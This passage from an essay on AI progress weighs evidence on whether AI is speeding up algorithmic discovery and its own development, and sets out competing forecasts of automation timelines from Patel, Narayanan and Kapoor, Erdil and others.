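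The evidence from research is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record of improvements to algorithms. METR called this somewhat puzzling, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple model advanced the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. Two months after METR's paper, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so METR's finding may already be out of date for theoretical work.

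In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If those changes took as much human effort as before and the other 12% took none, developers could make only about 14% more changes with the same total effort. But steering an agent usually takes less time than writing the code, so 14% is probably an underestimate.

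The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Jones describes for computer chips, a company may need AI's help just to keep up its usual pace. The October report is the better evidence about speed because it compared the abilities of successive models over time.

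### Why forecasts differ

Some people expect AI to transform the economy without getting better at unfamiliar problems. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025 that AI could automate most office work within about five years even if progress in algorithms stalled. In their view, office work is so valuable that companies would collect the data to train AI on each kind of job. An AI that is good only at familiar work can still do a job if its training data covers enough of it. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to create great value just by connecting ideas from different fields, up to the limit of what people can verify.

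The 1/*n* calculation supports this position in principle. If 10% of work were novel and AI took over the rest in 20 years, growth would be very fast even if AI didn't solve any novel problems. The position's main weakness is its assumption that training data can cover the other 90%. The details that matter in a job are often specific to one firm, change from month to month, and exist only in employees' heads.

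Patel made much the same objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), arguing that the most important ability AI lacked was learning on the job. Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one. Patel argued that no set of notes would be good enough, and that human employees become useful largely because they remember their mistakes and learn how the firm works.

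Learning of this kind differs from solving novel problems. A new accountant who learns which clients pay late is learning something that colleagues already know. Such learning would also undercut Liang's assumption that the novelty fraction is constant. With a constant fraction of 10%, a person would give an agent 100 instructions in 1,000 decisions. If the chance that the agent needs an instruction instead fell to 1 in *t* by the *t*th decision, the person would give only about 7. Liang considers a falling novelty fraction the most likely way for the model to fail.

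Patel has since become much less skeptical. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is weak evidence about learning on the job, because a proof requires no knowledge of a particular firm. But if AI can do the work of AI researchers, it might find a way for models to learn on the job, so the obstacle in the earlier argument could be real but be overcome sooner than the argument assumed.

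The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, which takes people and institutions time. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around the new source of power.

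In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Patel replied that people use slow adoption to excuse AI's missing abilities, and that an AI truly like a human employee should spread faster than human employees do, because it could read a firm's documents in minutes and copy what it had learned to every other instance. The argument is good for office work in ordinary firms but weaker for medicine or aviation, where regulators would still want evidence from years of use. The company that He and colleagues studied also took ten months to double its output, even with unlimited tools and strong pressure from management, though that is still very short compared with the decades that electricity took.

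Ege Erdil also has a longer timeline than many forecasters. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil disagrees with them more about timing than about how much AI could eventually do, since Erdil and Barnett expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Full automation would leave no work that only people could do, so the 1/*n* limit would no longer apply. Until then, growth could be fast or slow, depending on how much familiar work AI takes over.
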